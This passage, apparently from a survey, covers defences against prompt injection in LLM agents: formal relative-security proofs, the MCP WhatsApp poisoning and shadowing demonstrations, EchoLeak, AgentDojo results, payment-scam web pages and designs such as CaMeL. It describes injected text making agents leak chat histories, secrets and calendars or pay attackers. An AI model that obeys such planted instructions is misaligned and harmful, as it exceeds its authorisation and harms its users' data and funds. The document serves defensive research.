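Leak(*r*₁, *r*₂) means Act(*r*₁) = Act(*r*₂) and Obs(*r*₁) ≠ Obs(*r*₂)

Noninterference forbids all leaks. Relative security requires every leak of the real agent to be a leak of the reference agent too. With Sec(*r*) for the secrets that the agent reads in run *r*, the condition is

for all real runs *r*₁, *r*₂: Leak(*r*₁, *r*₂) ⟹ there are reference runs *v*₁, *v*₂ with Leak(*v*₁, *v*₂), Sec(*v*₁) = Sec(*r*₁) and Sec(*v*₂) = Sec(*r*₂)

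Each reference run must also start with the same memory and trusted inputs as the real run it matches. The attacker's content must be the same in *v*₁ and *v*₂, but it may differ from that in *r*₁ and *r*₂. In other words, if an injection lets the attacker distinguish two possible values of the user's data, some honest input must let the attacker distinguish them too.

This approach needs no release policy, because the plan's ordinary behaviour determines what the agent may disclose. It also does not need to identify which text caused an action. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) instead defines security through four properties of a single run: task alignment, action alignment, source authorization and data isolation. It uses idealised oracle functions to supply the information needed to judge whether a run has these properties.

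### Four small agents

Dongol tests the definition on minimal agents, each designed to raise one question. In Leaky Summariser, Alice asks for a summary of an email. The agent looks up her private account number, reads the email and shows her a summary. The email contains an instruction to fetch a page from the attacker's server with the account number in the address, and the model follows it. If the account number were different, the attacker's server would receive a different request. The reference agent never fetches anything, so it has no matching leak, and Leaky Summariser fails relative security.

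Fenced Summariser has the same plan, but its monitor withdraws the fetch tool once the agent reads untrusted content. Dongol calls this withdrawal a fence. The model still attempts the call, but the monitor denies it and the attacker sees nothing, so relative security holds.

The Meeting Reply agent sends Alice's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, as she authorised. An attacker sends an email that doesn't request a meeting but tells the agent to send the calendar, and the model obeys. The agent still counts as relatively secure, because the attacker could have learned the same thing from an honest request. However, it acted outside its authorisation and violated noninterference. Under robust declassification, another classical definition, an attacker must not be able to influence what an agent releases. Even Meeting Reply's honest plan fails that test unless the developer explicitly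 endorses its check for meeting requests.

Reset Code has the same plan as Meeting Reply, but the agent also has a private reset code. An injection makes the agent send the code along with the calendar. No email makes the reference agent send the code, so relative security fails. The favourable result for Meeting Reply therefore covers only the injection that Dongol modelled, and it could change if the agent had access to another secret.

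Leaky Summariser resembles a real attack that Invariant Labs reported in 2025. A user asks an agent to address the open issues in a public GitHub repository, where an attacker has filed an issue containing instructions. The agent follows them and publishes data from the user's private repositories in a pull request, a public proposal to change the code. In Dongol's model of the attack, a fence that withdraws the pull-request tool stops the leak, but it would also block a pull request that addressed the issues as the user asked.

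Dongol proved that if the reference agent discloses at most a certain amount about the user's data, a relatively secure agent discloses no more than that amount. Developers can therefore decide whether the real agent's disclosures are acceptable by examining the honest plan, without considering injections.

### The fence theorem

The fence theorem proves relative security for a whole class of agents at once. The monitor keeps a set *C* of tools that the agent may use. When the agent reads untrusted content, the monitor removes a fixed set *R* from *C*. The theorem states that the agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, under these conditions:

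- Each obeyed instruction makes one tool call, to a tool in *R*. The call can include any secret in the agent's memory, but the plan does not store its result.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. Its obedience cannot depend on a secret or on the monitor's responses.
- No later trusted input gives back a tool in *R*.

The result covers runs that end and an attacker who sees the contents and order of the calls the monitor allows, but doesn't see refused calls or measure how long the agent takes. The definition also compares only runs in which the same number of calls reach the attacker between one untrusted read and the next, so it can miss a secret revealed only by the number of those calls.

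The argument for the theorem compares the real agent with the reference agent as both run on the same inputs. Before the first untrusted read, the real model has received no text from the attacker, so both agents take the same steps. At that read, both monitors remove the tools in *R*.

From then on, the real agent can do one of two things at each step. If it follows the plan, the reference agent takes the same step, and the two monitors make the same decision because they are in the same state. If it makes an injected call, the call is to a tool in *R* and the monitor denies it. The denial changes neither the monitor's state, the plan's position nor the agent's memory, so the reference agent can simply wait. The proof maintains one link throughout:

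untrusted content is in the context ⟹ *C* ∩ *R* = ∅

Every real run therefore has a reference run with the same secrets, the same attacker content and the same visible calls, which is more than relative security requires. Dongol checked this proof and the other results in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

The condition about giving tools back is a problem for agents that process one request after another, because they need their tools again for the next one. In the agent Stale Loop, a new trusted report restores the sending tool while the previous email is still in the context. The model then obeys the old email and sends the new report to the attacker. A session fence solves this by restoring tools only when the model starts a new session with an empty context. For loops that never end, the theorem needs the further assumption that the model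 cannot keep obeying injections forever.

Developers get little guidance from the theorem on how to choose *R*, which determines how useful the agent is. To cover every injection, *R* must contain every tool that an injection might call. A summariser can do without its fetch tool, but the invoice assistant has to pay after it has read the invoice. It can't do its job if *R* includes the payment tool, but if *R* leaves that tool out, the theorem no longer covers an injection that requests a payment.

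Relative security does not measure this loss of usefulness, because the reference agent runs under the same monitor and loses the same tools. Even a monitor that denies every call makes any agent relatively secure, so developers need to measure task completion separately.

Developers must also repeat the analysis whenever they change the tools. Leaky Summariser is secure with only an inbox or only the fetch tool, but it leaks with both. Removing a tool can also make a secure agent insecure. Suppose a plan deliberately sends the attacker a secret, and an injection sends the same secret by fetching an address. The agent is relatively secure while the plan can send its message, because the reference agent discloses the secret too. If the developer removes the sending tool, the reference agent no longer discloses the secret, but the real agent still leaks it through the injected fetch.

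### Where the fence has to go

A plan can also raise the fence itself, by calling a command named Lock that withdraws the sending tool for the rest of the run. Dongol uses three agents that differ in when they do this:

| Agent | When it locks | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Late Fence | After reading the email and then a secret | The secret, and anything already in memory |
| Middle Fence | After the email but before the secret | Anything already in memory |
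| Early Fence | Before the email | Nothing |

Middle Fence can leak whatever is already in the agent's memory when the injection arrives, even though the agent does not yet have the secret. Agents rarely start with an empty memory. The invoice assistant, for example, begins each task with stored supplier details, and it can send those out if it obeys an injection after reading the email but before the lock.

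A barrier against prompt injection has to take effect no later than the first untrusted read, because an injection supplies a new call that the model may make at any point after reading it. The comparison with processors is misleading here. A processor's barrier can go just before the existing instruction that would leak, because speculation affects only the timing of the program's own instructions.

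### Hijacking without a leak

Relative security is a definition of secrecy, so an injection can satisfy it and still cause serious harm. Dongol (2026), in *Relativising Integrity and Robustness*, extended the comparison to an agent's actions. Let TE(*r*) be the ordered list of the trusted inputs and effects in run *r*, where effects are the tool calls that the monitor allows. An agent has relative integrity if, whenever something other than the trusted inputs can change this list, some reference run *v* from a corresponding start satisfies

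TE(*v*) = TE(*r*)

In Dongol's example, a user asks an agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. If the invoice contains an instruction to pay Mallory £1,000 as well, and the agent obeys, relative integrity fails because no invoice makes the reference agent pay twice. Obeying an instruction to delete Bob's email afterwards also violates it. But if the agent obeys an instruction to change the payee to Mallory, relative integrity holds, because the reference agent would make the same payment from an invoice that named Mallory as the payee.

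This last verdict holds even if the agent pays a thief, because the method counts only the extra power an attacker gains when the agent obeys injected instructions. The weakness is that the plan lets an invoice choose the payee. Dongol's remedy is to add a check to the plan, such as paying only known contacts. Relative integrity does not provide data-flow isolation, because an agent can have it while untrusted content chooses every argument that the plan takes from an invoice.

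Two published attacks show that secrecy and integrity are independent. In a banking task from the AgentDojo benchmark, a bill contains an instruction to also send the attacker a fixed sum. The extra transfer reveals nothing, so relative security holds, but the agent pays twice, so relative integrity fails. In EchoLeak, an email made Microsoft 365 Copilot include in its answer an image whose address contained the user's data. The user's software fetched the image through an approved service, which forwarded the request and the data in it to the attacker, so relative security fails. Relative integrity holds in Dongol's model because the plan already included fetching an image, and an honest email could have contained the same address.

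The fence theorem extends to relative integrity under the same conditions, so a fence prevents both attacks. However, it also blocks payment of the genuine bill and the images in legitimate emails. A list of approved payees is less disruptive because it stops the transfer to the attacker but allows payment of the bill. It would not stop an injection that pays an approved company a second time.

### Agents and attacks outside the theorem

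The fence theorem's largest exclusion is agents without a fixed plan. An ordinary agent loop has no plan for a reference agent to follow, so there is nothing to compare the real agent with. Most developers would build the invoice assistant this way. To use the theorem, they would first have to redesign the assistant so that a trusted program runs a plan made before any email arrives. The program's surroundings would also have to meet certain assumptions, such as that every tool call goes through the monitor.

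Dongol's first framework also doesn't cover interactive tools. A call returns only whether the monitor allowed it, and all other outside data arrives through separate reads. A search engine controlled by an attacker doesn't fit, because the attacker sees the query, which may contain the user's data, before choosing the reply.

Dongol also lists poisoned tool descriptions, in which a tool's documentation contains the injection, as out of scope. But an appendix models two such attacks by treating the descriptions as the first untrusted content the agent reads. A fence then has to take effect at the start of the session and withdraw every tool except the one the user's request needs. The proof still depends on a trusted program making the planned call, but in the reported attacks the model itself decided whom to email, so a poisoned description could redirect the message.

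The conditions on obedience are also idealised. A real model may read secrets and refusals in the same context as an injection, so whether it obeys could depend on either. An injection may also be a program instead of a single call, and it can then leak data without calling any tool by overwriting a variable that the plan later sends. An attacker who can time replies may learn information that the main theorem does not cover. One scheme for approving exact messages fails this way.

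### The guessing problem

Relative security can also tolerate an injection that reveals far more than the reference agent does. Suppose the reference agent reads one guess from the attacker and reveals only whether it equals a secret code, while an injection makes the real agent send the entire code. The attacker could distinguish any two possible codes by guessing one of them, so every leak by the real agent has a match in the reference agent, and the real agent is relatively secure. But if the code has four digits, an attacker without the injection might need 9,999 guesses to learn what the injection reveals in one message.

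The definition permits this because the reference agent's guess can vary with the pair of codes being compared, as if the attacker already knew the pair. Dongol's stricter version, uniform relative security, requires a fixed rule that converts the attacker's real input into the reference agent's input without using the secrets. The rule produces the same guess for every pair, and that guess cannot distinguish two codes if it matches neither, so the injected disclosure fails the test. The fence theorem satisfies the stricter version because its proof gives both agents the same input.

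Dongol's second paper shows how the problem could arise in a customer support agent. The agent has a customer's order details and credential, and asks a model whether an incoming email contains that credential. An attacker writes that the model has already verified the sender, and the model answers yes. Relative security holds because the honest agent already confirms or rejects guesses. Relative integrity also holds because a customer with the right credential would receive the same reply. Yet the attacker's email works for every customer, while an honest email works only for the customer whose credential it contains.

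Relative robustness is a further property that rules this out. It requires the same reference runs to reproduce both the leak and the actions that accompany it. Dongol illustrated the weakness with recorded answers from Tensor Trust, an online game in which players write prompts to protect accounts with access codes. One 18-character input, with only a placeholder where the code should be, opened 43 of the 77 accounts on which players had tried it and whose defences otherwise worked. Those 43 accounts used 36 different codes. The fix is to have the model extract the credential from the email and ordinary code compare it with the correct one. The support agent then has relative robustness however the model behaves, and it can still serve genuine customers if the model extracts their credentials correctly.

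## Tool results and tool descriptions

Dongol's first framework leaves out interactive tools and covers poisoned tool descriptions only in an appendix. Ordinary agents are exposed to both. Many developers connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard in which a separate program (the server) offers tools to the agent's own software (the client). Its maintainers counted close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits when they released a new version in July (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

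### How outside text arrives

The most familiar route for prompt injection is the content a tool returns. Anyone who can write a web page, an email or a comment on a shared document can add text to that content, and so can whoever runs the tool. An injection in this text first changes where the model thinks the text came from. It affects what the model trusts in its stored data only if the model saves something. It uses the agent's existing permissions but doesn't usually add to them.

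Error messages are meant to make the model do something differently. Under the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July specification, clients should pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct itself and try again. The server writes the message and may include some of the outside text that caused the failure. As with other returned content, that text then appears to come from the tool rather than from its original source. A model that expects advice on fixing a date may also accept advice to buy a licence.

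A tool's definition consists mainly of a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which formally lists the inputs the tool accepts. The server's maintainers write all of it, and the model reads it before choosing a tool. A definition can therefore change the perceived source for a whole session, even if the model never calls the tool.

Definitions can also affect permissions. They may include annotations, such as a flag marking a tool as read-only, and a client may skip user confirmation for tools with that flag. In a March post on annotations, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) warn that a server can set the flag on a tool that deletes files. Tool names cause a similar problem because they are unique only within one server. If a client records the user's approval of "search" by name alone, another server's "search" could inherit that approval.

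An attacker can also write a reply after seeing the agent's query. The operator of a hostile search tool, for example, can tailor an injection to the search terms and learn from the next query whether it worked. An MCP server can also answer a call by asking for more input, such as with a form requesting the user's GitHub username, and the client then repeats the call with the answer attached. These replies change the perceived source just as a fixed web page does, but they give the attacker the feedback that adaptive attacks need.

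### Poisoning and shadowing

Tool description poisoning means putting an injection in a tool's description. If the injection changes how the agent uses a different server's tool, the attack is called shadowing. The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated both in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (April 2025). Its researchers connected an agent to a trusted server that could read and send WhatsApp messages, and to a second, malicious server.

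The second server offered a tool that returned a random fact of the day. Its description was harmless when the user approved it, but the server replaced the description the next time it started. According to the new text, WhatsApp messages had to go through a proxy number, which belonged to the attacker, and each had to include the user's earlier messages as proof of identity. When the user next sent a message, the agent followed these directions and sent the chat history to the attacker.

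The agent never called the fact-of-the-day tool, so running the attacker's server in a sandbox would not have helped. WhatsApp's encryption didn't help either, because the agent sent the data as an ordinary message from the user's own account. The client asked the user to confirm the message, but the dialog showed an unfamiliar phone number and the word "Hi", and the user had to scroll far to the right to see the stolen text.

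In a second experiment, the attacker had no server and only sent the user a WhatsApp message. The agent read the message when it listed recent chats, then leaked the user's contacts. This attack took more work because the researchers had to make their text look like the end of one record in the tool's output. Invariant Labs suggested that models may give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, or that results are less prominent in the context.

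Microsoft (2026) describes the same technique in a setting like the invoice assistant's. A finance team connects its agent to an outside service that checks suppliers' bank details. A developer of that service adds an instruction to the tool's description to collect the last thirty unpaid invoices and attach a summary to each check, supposedly to help detect fraud. When an analyst asks a routine question about a supplier, the agent sends the service the summary along with the bank details, and the service returns a plausible answer. Every step uses an approved tool and the analyst's own permissions, so by default no alert may appear.

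### Later changes to the protocol

MCP has changed several times since the WhatsApp demonstration. The June 2025 version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) lets a tool declare the structure of its output and requires clients to distrust annotations unless they come from trusted servers. The November version of the Model Context Protocol (2025) updated the security guidance. By March 2026, five proposals for new annotations were open, some meant to mark sensitive data or untrusted output. The maintainers pointed out that annotations are only hints and cannot make a model resist injection.

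The July 2026 version removed sessions from the protocol. A server's tool list may no longer differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request. But the list may still change over time, so the rules still permit a server to swap a description after approval. The version also tightened the rules for authorising clients and let them cache the tool list for a stated period, which reduces traffic but doesn't establish that the descriptions are safe.

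None of the revisions listed in the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) requires signing tool descriptions, detecting changes in them or asking the user to approve them again. A tool definition has no standard field for a version number or a fingerprint. A draft submitted to the IETF, which publishes internet standards, proposes signed definitions and a way to detect later changes. For now, each client has to provide this protection itself.

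### The AgentDojo benchmark

Researchers often measure injection through tool results with AgentDojo, which supplied the banking attack and several of the defence results discussed earlier. Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentDojo*, built four simulated environments with tools that read and change their data. Each environment has user tasks, such as paying a bill, and injection tasks, such as sending money to the attacker. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment:

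| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The injection goes where a stranger could plausibly write, such as the body of an email the agent will read during the task. After the run, ordinary code inspects the environment to see whether the agent paid the bill and whether the attacker received any money. The researchers did not use a language model as the judge because an injection might mislead it too.

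AgentDojo reports three metrics. Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of security cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. Targeted attack success rate is the share of those cases in which the attacker achieves their goal. All three are necessary because an agent that does nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. A low rate can also reflect a lack of capability. In the 2024 tests, more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weaker ones often failed to carry out the attacker's task.

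AgentDojo had more than 900 pairs of tasks by 2026, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026). Debenedetti and colleagues designed it to accept new attacks because a defence can easily block any particular one, but many studies run it with a fixed set. Even a defence that blocks every attack in such a test may occasionally fail. If the original 629 cases were a random sample of attacks, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 0.5%, at 95% confidence. Real attackers do not choose at random, so their success rate could be higher.

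A fixed set of test injections can also miss a whole route into the agent. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026) used AgentDojo to put the same injection either in a tool's result or in its description. Across 13 models, moving the injection reversed which model appeared safer in 35 of the 78 possible pairs. Gemini 3 Flash followed 8.8% of injections in results and 74.6% in descriptions, while GPT-4.1 followed 54.9% in results and 6.8% in descriptions. Invariant Labs' suggestion that descriptions have more authority is therefore right for some models and wrong for others.

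Testing only tool results underestimated a model's worse rate by 9.1 percentage points on average. Two models accounted for much of that average, and the median was 1.4 points. Prompt sandwiching and spotlighting worked much better against injections in results than in descriptions, while a filter that also examined descriptions reduced both kinds.

Wang and colleagues surveyed 78 papers and found that most benchmarks use tasks that the user's request specifies completely. A defence can score well on these tasks by ignoring whatever the tools return, but it would fail when the user asks the agent to follow the steps in a file. The group built a benchmark of such context-dependent tasks and tested eight defences, none of which combined strong security, high usefulness and low delay. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark that *StepGuard* (2026) uses, includes helpful instructions from third parties,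 so a defence that rejects all outside instructions loses points.

### Attacks in the wild

Criminals now write web pages for AI agents to read. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, published by the security company Zscaler in July 2026, describes two such campaigns. The first used a page that posed as documentation for a Python library and appeared high in search results. Off-screen text and search-engine metadata described an error that the reader could fix only by buying a $3 licence key. The page offered a card payment link and code that would send about 0.0012 ether, a cryptocurrency, to a fixed wallet. After payment, it generated a fake key. Ten GitHub repositories linked to similar sites.

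The second campaign imitated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text instructed models to treat the fake site's address as authoritative and rank it first in answers to questions about DeBank. An agent deceived by this text could send its user to the fraudulent site, although the text did not ask the agent to make a payment.

Zscaler then tested 26 models in a sandbox with simulated funds and no spending limit. In the first campaign, four of them made the payment: two Meta Llama models and two Google Gemini models. In the second, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake site when given other web sources but not the real site, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when given only the fake site. No model accepted it when the real site was available for comparison.

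The evidence confirms that attackers published these pages and that some models would pay, but not that any agent lost real money. The wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the price on the page, so they may have come from earlier scams. Even a payment of the right size could have come from a person, because the page also showed its payment options to human visitors. Zscaler's Amit Banker told SC Media that the price may be deliberately small, to stay within agents' spending limits and avoid fraud alerts.

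The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, says the campaigns caused financial losses, but Zscaler's report does not show any. Microsoft says that attackers used description poisoning against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it identifies no victim and reports no losses.

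Other reports suggest that attempts are becoming more common. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* describes web-based injections that the security group observed in the wild. In August, Underhill (2026) reported in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

### Approved and pinned descriptions

A client can prevent the swap in the WhatsApp demonstration by pinning the tool's definition. When the user or a security team approves a tool, the client stores a hash of the definition (a short fingerprint that changes if any of the text changes). Each time the server sends the definition again, the client recomputes the hash and withholds the tool if the hashes differ. Someone then has to review the new version. Microsoft recommends reviewing these changes as strictly as changes to an agent's system prompt, since both can redirect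 the agent.

The hash has to cover everything the model reads. In *hardened-mcp-server*, a personal project by jkelly-dev1, pinning only what the approval dialog displayed caught one of eight changes. Attackers can also put instructions in the schema, for example in the description of a single input field. The client should store the hash under an identifier it assigned itself, because MCP does not guarantee that server names are unique.

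Pinning cannot help if the description was already malicious when the reviewer approved it. A signature has the same limit, because it proves who wrote the text but not that the writer is honest. Pinning also doesn't cover the server's behaviour, so the operator can keep the approved description and start returning injections in the results, or copy every query to an attacker.

### Typed and narrow outputs

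A tool that returns only a number cannot pass an injected sentence to the model. MCP supports this kind of restriction through output schemas, which define the type of each field. Servers that declare a schema must follow it, and clients should check the results against it. For the invoice assistant, a narrow tool might return an amount, a date and a supplier number instead of the whole email. An instruction to forward the inbox would not fit in any of those fields, so the model would never read it.

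The protection from checking structured output depends on the field types. The MCP specification's example is a weather tool that returns temperature and humidity as numbers and conditions as a string. A string can hold any text, so an injection in the conditions field would pass the check. Limiting that field to a short list of values, such as "sunny" and "rain", would exclude it. The client also has to keep the rest of the reply away from the model, because MCP recommends that servers repeat structured output as ordinary text for older clients. Error messages need similar limits, for example a fixed set of codes.

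A schema check accepts a false value if it has the right type and format, as an attacker's account number on a fraudulent invoice would. Typing therefore protects the choice of action much better than its details. It reduces the attacker's options, since a yes-or-no field allows only two replies, but one wrong reply may be enough if the question is whether to approve a payment. Checking the value requires an independent source, such as the company's own record of the supplier's account.

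Narrow outputs, such as a single number, also exclude useful information. An agent that has to answer a supplier's explanation of a disputed charge needs the text of that explanation.

### Tools granted for each task

An agent can't call a tool that its software has not made available, so a client can grant only the tools that the current task requires and reject every other call. Microsoft advises companies to turn off the setting that gives an agent access to every tool on a server. In the WhatsApp demonstration, a client that loaded only the messaging tools would also have kept the poisoned description out of the context, because that description belonged to a fact-of-the-day tool that isn't needed to send a message.

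The client should assess the risk of its tools as a group. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers note that an email search tool is neither safe nor dangerous by itself. Data theft becomes possible when one session combines private data, untrusted content and a way to send information out, a combination Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". Users often create this combination by accident when they connect several servers.

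Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *AgentSecBench*, give a bound for removing untrusted instructions before the model reads them and also checking its calls. Let *q* be the probability that the filter leaves a forbidden instruction visible, δ the greatest probability that the model requests the forbidden action without seeing the instruction, and *r* the greatest probability that the check misses such a request. The probability that the action takes place is then at most

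*r*(*q* + (1 − *q*)δ)

If *q* is 10%, δ is 0.1% and *r* is 5%, the bound is about 0.5%. A warning label around the text leaves *q* at 100%, because the model still reads the instruction, so the bound rises to 5%. The bound covers only instructions and actions that the developer can identify exactly. It excludes paraphrases, which can escape the filter, and harmful uses of permitted tools, which are not on the forbidden list.

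Someone also has to choose the tools before an attacker can influence the choice. If a model chooses tools by reading their descriptions, a poisoned description can make the model more likely to choose that tool. Sakib and colleagues cite earlier attacks that did this. A developer can avoid the problem by fixing the list of tools for each type of task, but the agent then cannot handle an unexpected request.

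Restricting the invoice assistant to the tools it needs, like fencing off untrusted text, can't by itself stop an injected payment, because the assistant still needs its payment tool after it reads the email. Stopping the payment requires either a planner that never reads the email or a separate check on the payment itself.

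## Separating the model that plans from the model that reads

A planner is a model that chooses an agent's actions and never reads untrusted content. A reader is a model that reads untrusted content and has no tools. If the invoice assistant had both, an email asking for an extra payment would reach only the reader, which cannot pay anyone. But paying a real invoice still requires an amount and a payee, and if those values come from the reader, an attacker may have chosen them.

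### Six design patterns

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) doubted that general-purpose agents built on current language models could offer reliable safety guarantees, so they described six kinds of restricted agent in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. All six follow the rule that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger a harmful action.

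| Pattern | How it works | What untrusted content can still influence |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into predefined actions and never reads their results | What the user sees in the results, but no further action |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes a list of tool calls before it reads any untrusted data | The details of those calls, such as the text of an email |
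| Map-reduce | A separate reader gives a restricted answer about each document, and a later step combines the answers | The answer about the attacker's own document |
| Dual model | The planner refers to the reader's output by name without seeing it | The values behind the names |
| Code then execute | The planner writes a program that calls tools and readers | Values in the program, and which of its branches run |
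| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request once the model has acted on it | The action that the request led to, but not the wording of the reply |

The action selector is the strictest because nothing comes back to the model. It suits a customer service chatbot that can send customers a link to their last order or direct them to the page for changing a password. The invoice assistant could not use it to work out what a supplier is owed.

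The plan-then-execute design, which Dongol's proofs assume, feeds tool results back to the model. If a user asks an assistant to email the day's schedule to a boss, text hidden in a calendar entry can't change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole body of the email.

Map-reduce limits what each reader can return. To collect a month's invoices from a folder, for example, the agent starts one reader per file, and each reader answers only whether its file is an invoice. A malicious file can cause its reader to misclassify it as an invoice, but the file's author could have got the same result by submitting a real invoice. The file cannot affect the answer for any other file. The combining step must be either ordinary code that tolerates a few false answers or a model that receives only a safe format, such as a number.

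Context minimisation deals with requests that are hostile or contain text the user pasted from a hostile page. A car dealer's chatbot might turn a customer's question into a database query for current offers, then delete the question before writing the reply. If the question contained an instruction to grant a large discount, that instruction is no longer in the model's context when it quotes a price.

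### The dual-model design

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, April 2023) introduced the pattern of pairing a privileged model with a quarantined one. The privileged model takes the user's requests and can call tools. The quarantined model reads untrusted text, has no tools, and might "go rogue at any moment". Ordinary software, called the controller, passes work between them.

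When the user asks for a summary of the latest email, the privileged model requests the email from the controller. The controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and returns only that name to the privileged model. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the text to the quarantined model, stores the summary as $VAR2 and reports that it is ready. The privileged model then has the controller show $VAR2 to the user, without ever receiving the text of the email or the summary.

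Willison allowed one exception, for when the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list of categories. Software can then check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the privileged model. The privileged model must refer to free text only by a variable name, without seeing the text itself, because a summary of an injection may contain the injection.

He called his own solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build, and a single mistake that passes untrusted text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker can also use a summary to trick its reader into harmful actions, such as pasting encoded private data into a website.

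### CaMeL

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, introduced CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning"), which fixes a flaw in the dual-model design. Willison (2025) wrote in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* that the flaw was new to him.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested in their last meeting. Bob's address and the document's name are both in a file of meeting notes. The planner receives the request and the tool descriptions, and writes a program in a restricted version of Python. In simplified form, the program might be:

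```
notes    = find_meeting_notes()
name     = reader("Which document did Bob request?", notes)
address  = reader("What is Bob's email address?", notes)
document = fetch_document(name)
send_email(to=address, attachment=document)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. When the program needs a value from the notes, the interpreter calls the reader, whose answer must have the type the program specifies, such as an email address. Text in the notes cannot add lines to the program.

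Suppose an attacker can edit the notes and either replaces Bob's address or adds an instruction that makes the reader return a different one. The reader returns a well-formed address, the interpreter inserts it in the last line, and the document goes to the attacker. The agent still calls the right tools in the right order because separating the two models protects the control flow, but that separation doesn't protect the data flow.

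CaMeL closes this gap with capabilities, which are labels recording where each value came from and who may read it. The interpreter tracks which values it computed from which others, so the address is labeled as untrusted because it came from the notes. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a function that checks the labels on the arguments and allows or refuses the call. A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient, or one who already has permission to read the attachment. The attacker's address fails both tests, so CaMeL blocks the email or asks the user.

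Bob's real address comes from the same notes, so its label is just as untrusted as the attacker's. CaMeL can send the email without asking the user only if Bob appears in an independent source, such as the user's contacts or the document's sharing settings. It therefore checks whether an address is permitted, not whether it is genuine, and somebody has to write and maintain the rules for that check. The DeepMind team listed this burden among CaMeL's limitations, along with the risk that users who receive too many approval requests will stop reading them.

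CaMeL's protection depends on its policies. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL without policies on the model MiMo-v2.5, and 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded. With the policies on, every attack failed, but the agent completed far fewer tasks. The researchers also found gaps in CaMeL's label tracking.

The design also has a privacy benefit. Extracting a value is easier than writing a program, so the reader can be a small model on the user's own machine. The company that runs the planner then never receives the contents of the user's files.

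### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's designers wrote in 2025 that it "effectively solves" the AgentDojo benchmark. When other groups tested it in 2026, no injection succeeded, but agents using CaMeL completed only about half as many tasks when there was no attack. *AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of tasks completed without an attack fell from 63.5% to 30.0% with GPT-4o mini. *Trident* (2026) reports a fall from 82.5% to 42.3% with GPT-4.1, and from 86.6% to 46.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

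The undefended Sonnet 4.5 agent also resisted every injection, so in that test CaMeL reduced usefulness by 40 percentage points without preventing any attacks. It would show an advantage only against attacks that the benchmark lacks. The loss of usefulness may be smaller in practice, because the *Trident* tests ended a run when a call broke a policy, whereas a real system could ask the user instead. That would allow some tasks to finish but interrupt the user more often.

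### Tasks whose next step is in the data

The main objection to planning in advance is that the next step of some tasks appears only in untrusted content. In an example from *Trident*, a manager forwards a caterer's email about a team event, and the user asks the agent to handle whatever requests it contains. The email includes an invoice and several other requests. A planner that never reads the email can't determine which tools the task needs.

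Requests differ in how much of the task depends on the data the model reads. A request to tell Jane that the user is running late specifies the whole task. The caterer request specifies the sender, the event and the account to pay from, but not the actions. "Do what Jane's email says" lets the email determine the whole task, so no policy can always distinguish what the user wants from what an attacker wants.

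Even a fully specified task can require a new plan when something breaks. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) describes agents that must check updated documentation or switch to another service address partway through a job. With a fixed plan, such an agent can repeat the same failing call and never finish.

AgentDojo understates this problem, because only 20 of its 97 user tasks depend on data in this way. *Trident* introduces the ReplanInject benchmark, where the content decides part of the plan in 43 of 45 tasks. Without an attack, CaMeL completed 7.4% of the tasks with GPT-4.1 and 8.9% with Sonnet 4.5. Across 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, most of them under attack, it finished the task 116 times. In 574 of those runs, a policy refused a call that contained nothing from the attacker, because the call depended on untrusted data. In another 377, the reader failed to extract a value.

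A planner can also defeat the separation by doing what the user asks. Garby and colleagues gave CaMeL a task to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the planner wrote a loop that interpreted each instruction in the file and called the matching tool. The program was fixed in advance, but the file's contents now determined which actions it took, so an injection in the file could trigger any action.

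The usual response is to ask the user to approve actions that depend on untrusted data. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the attacker can then try to deceive the user. It says there is no principled account of which tasks that require such actions can be secured, and calls this the "deepest open problem" for these defences.

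### Complete plans for computer use

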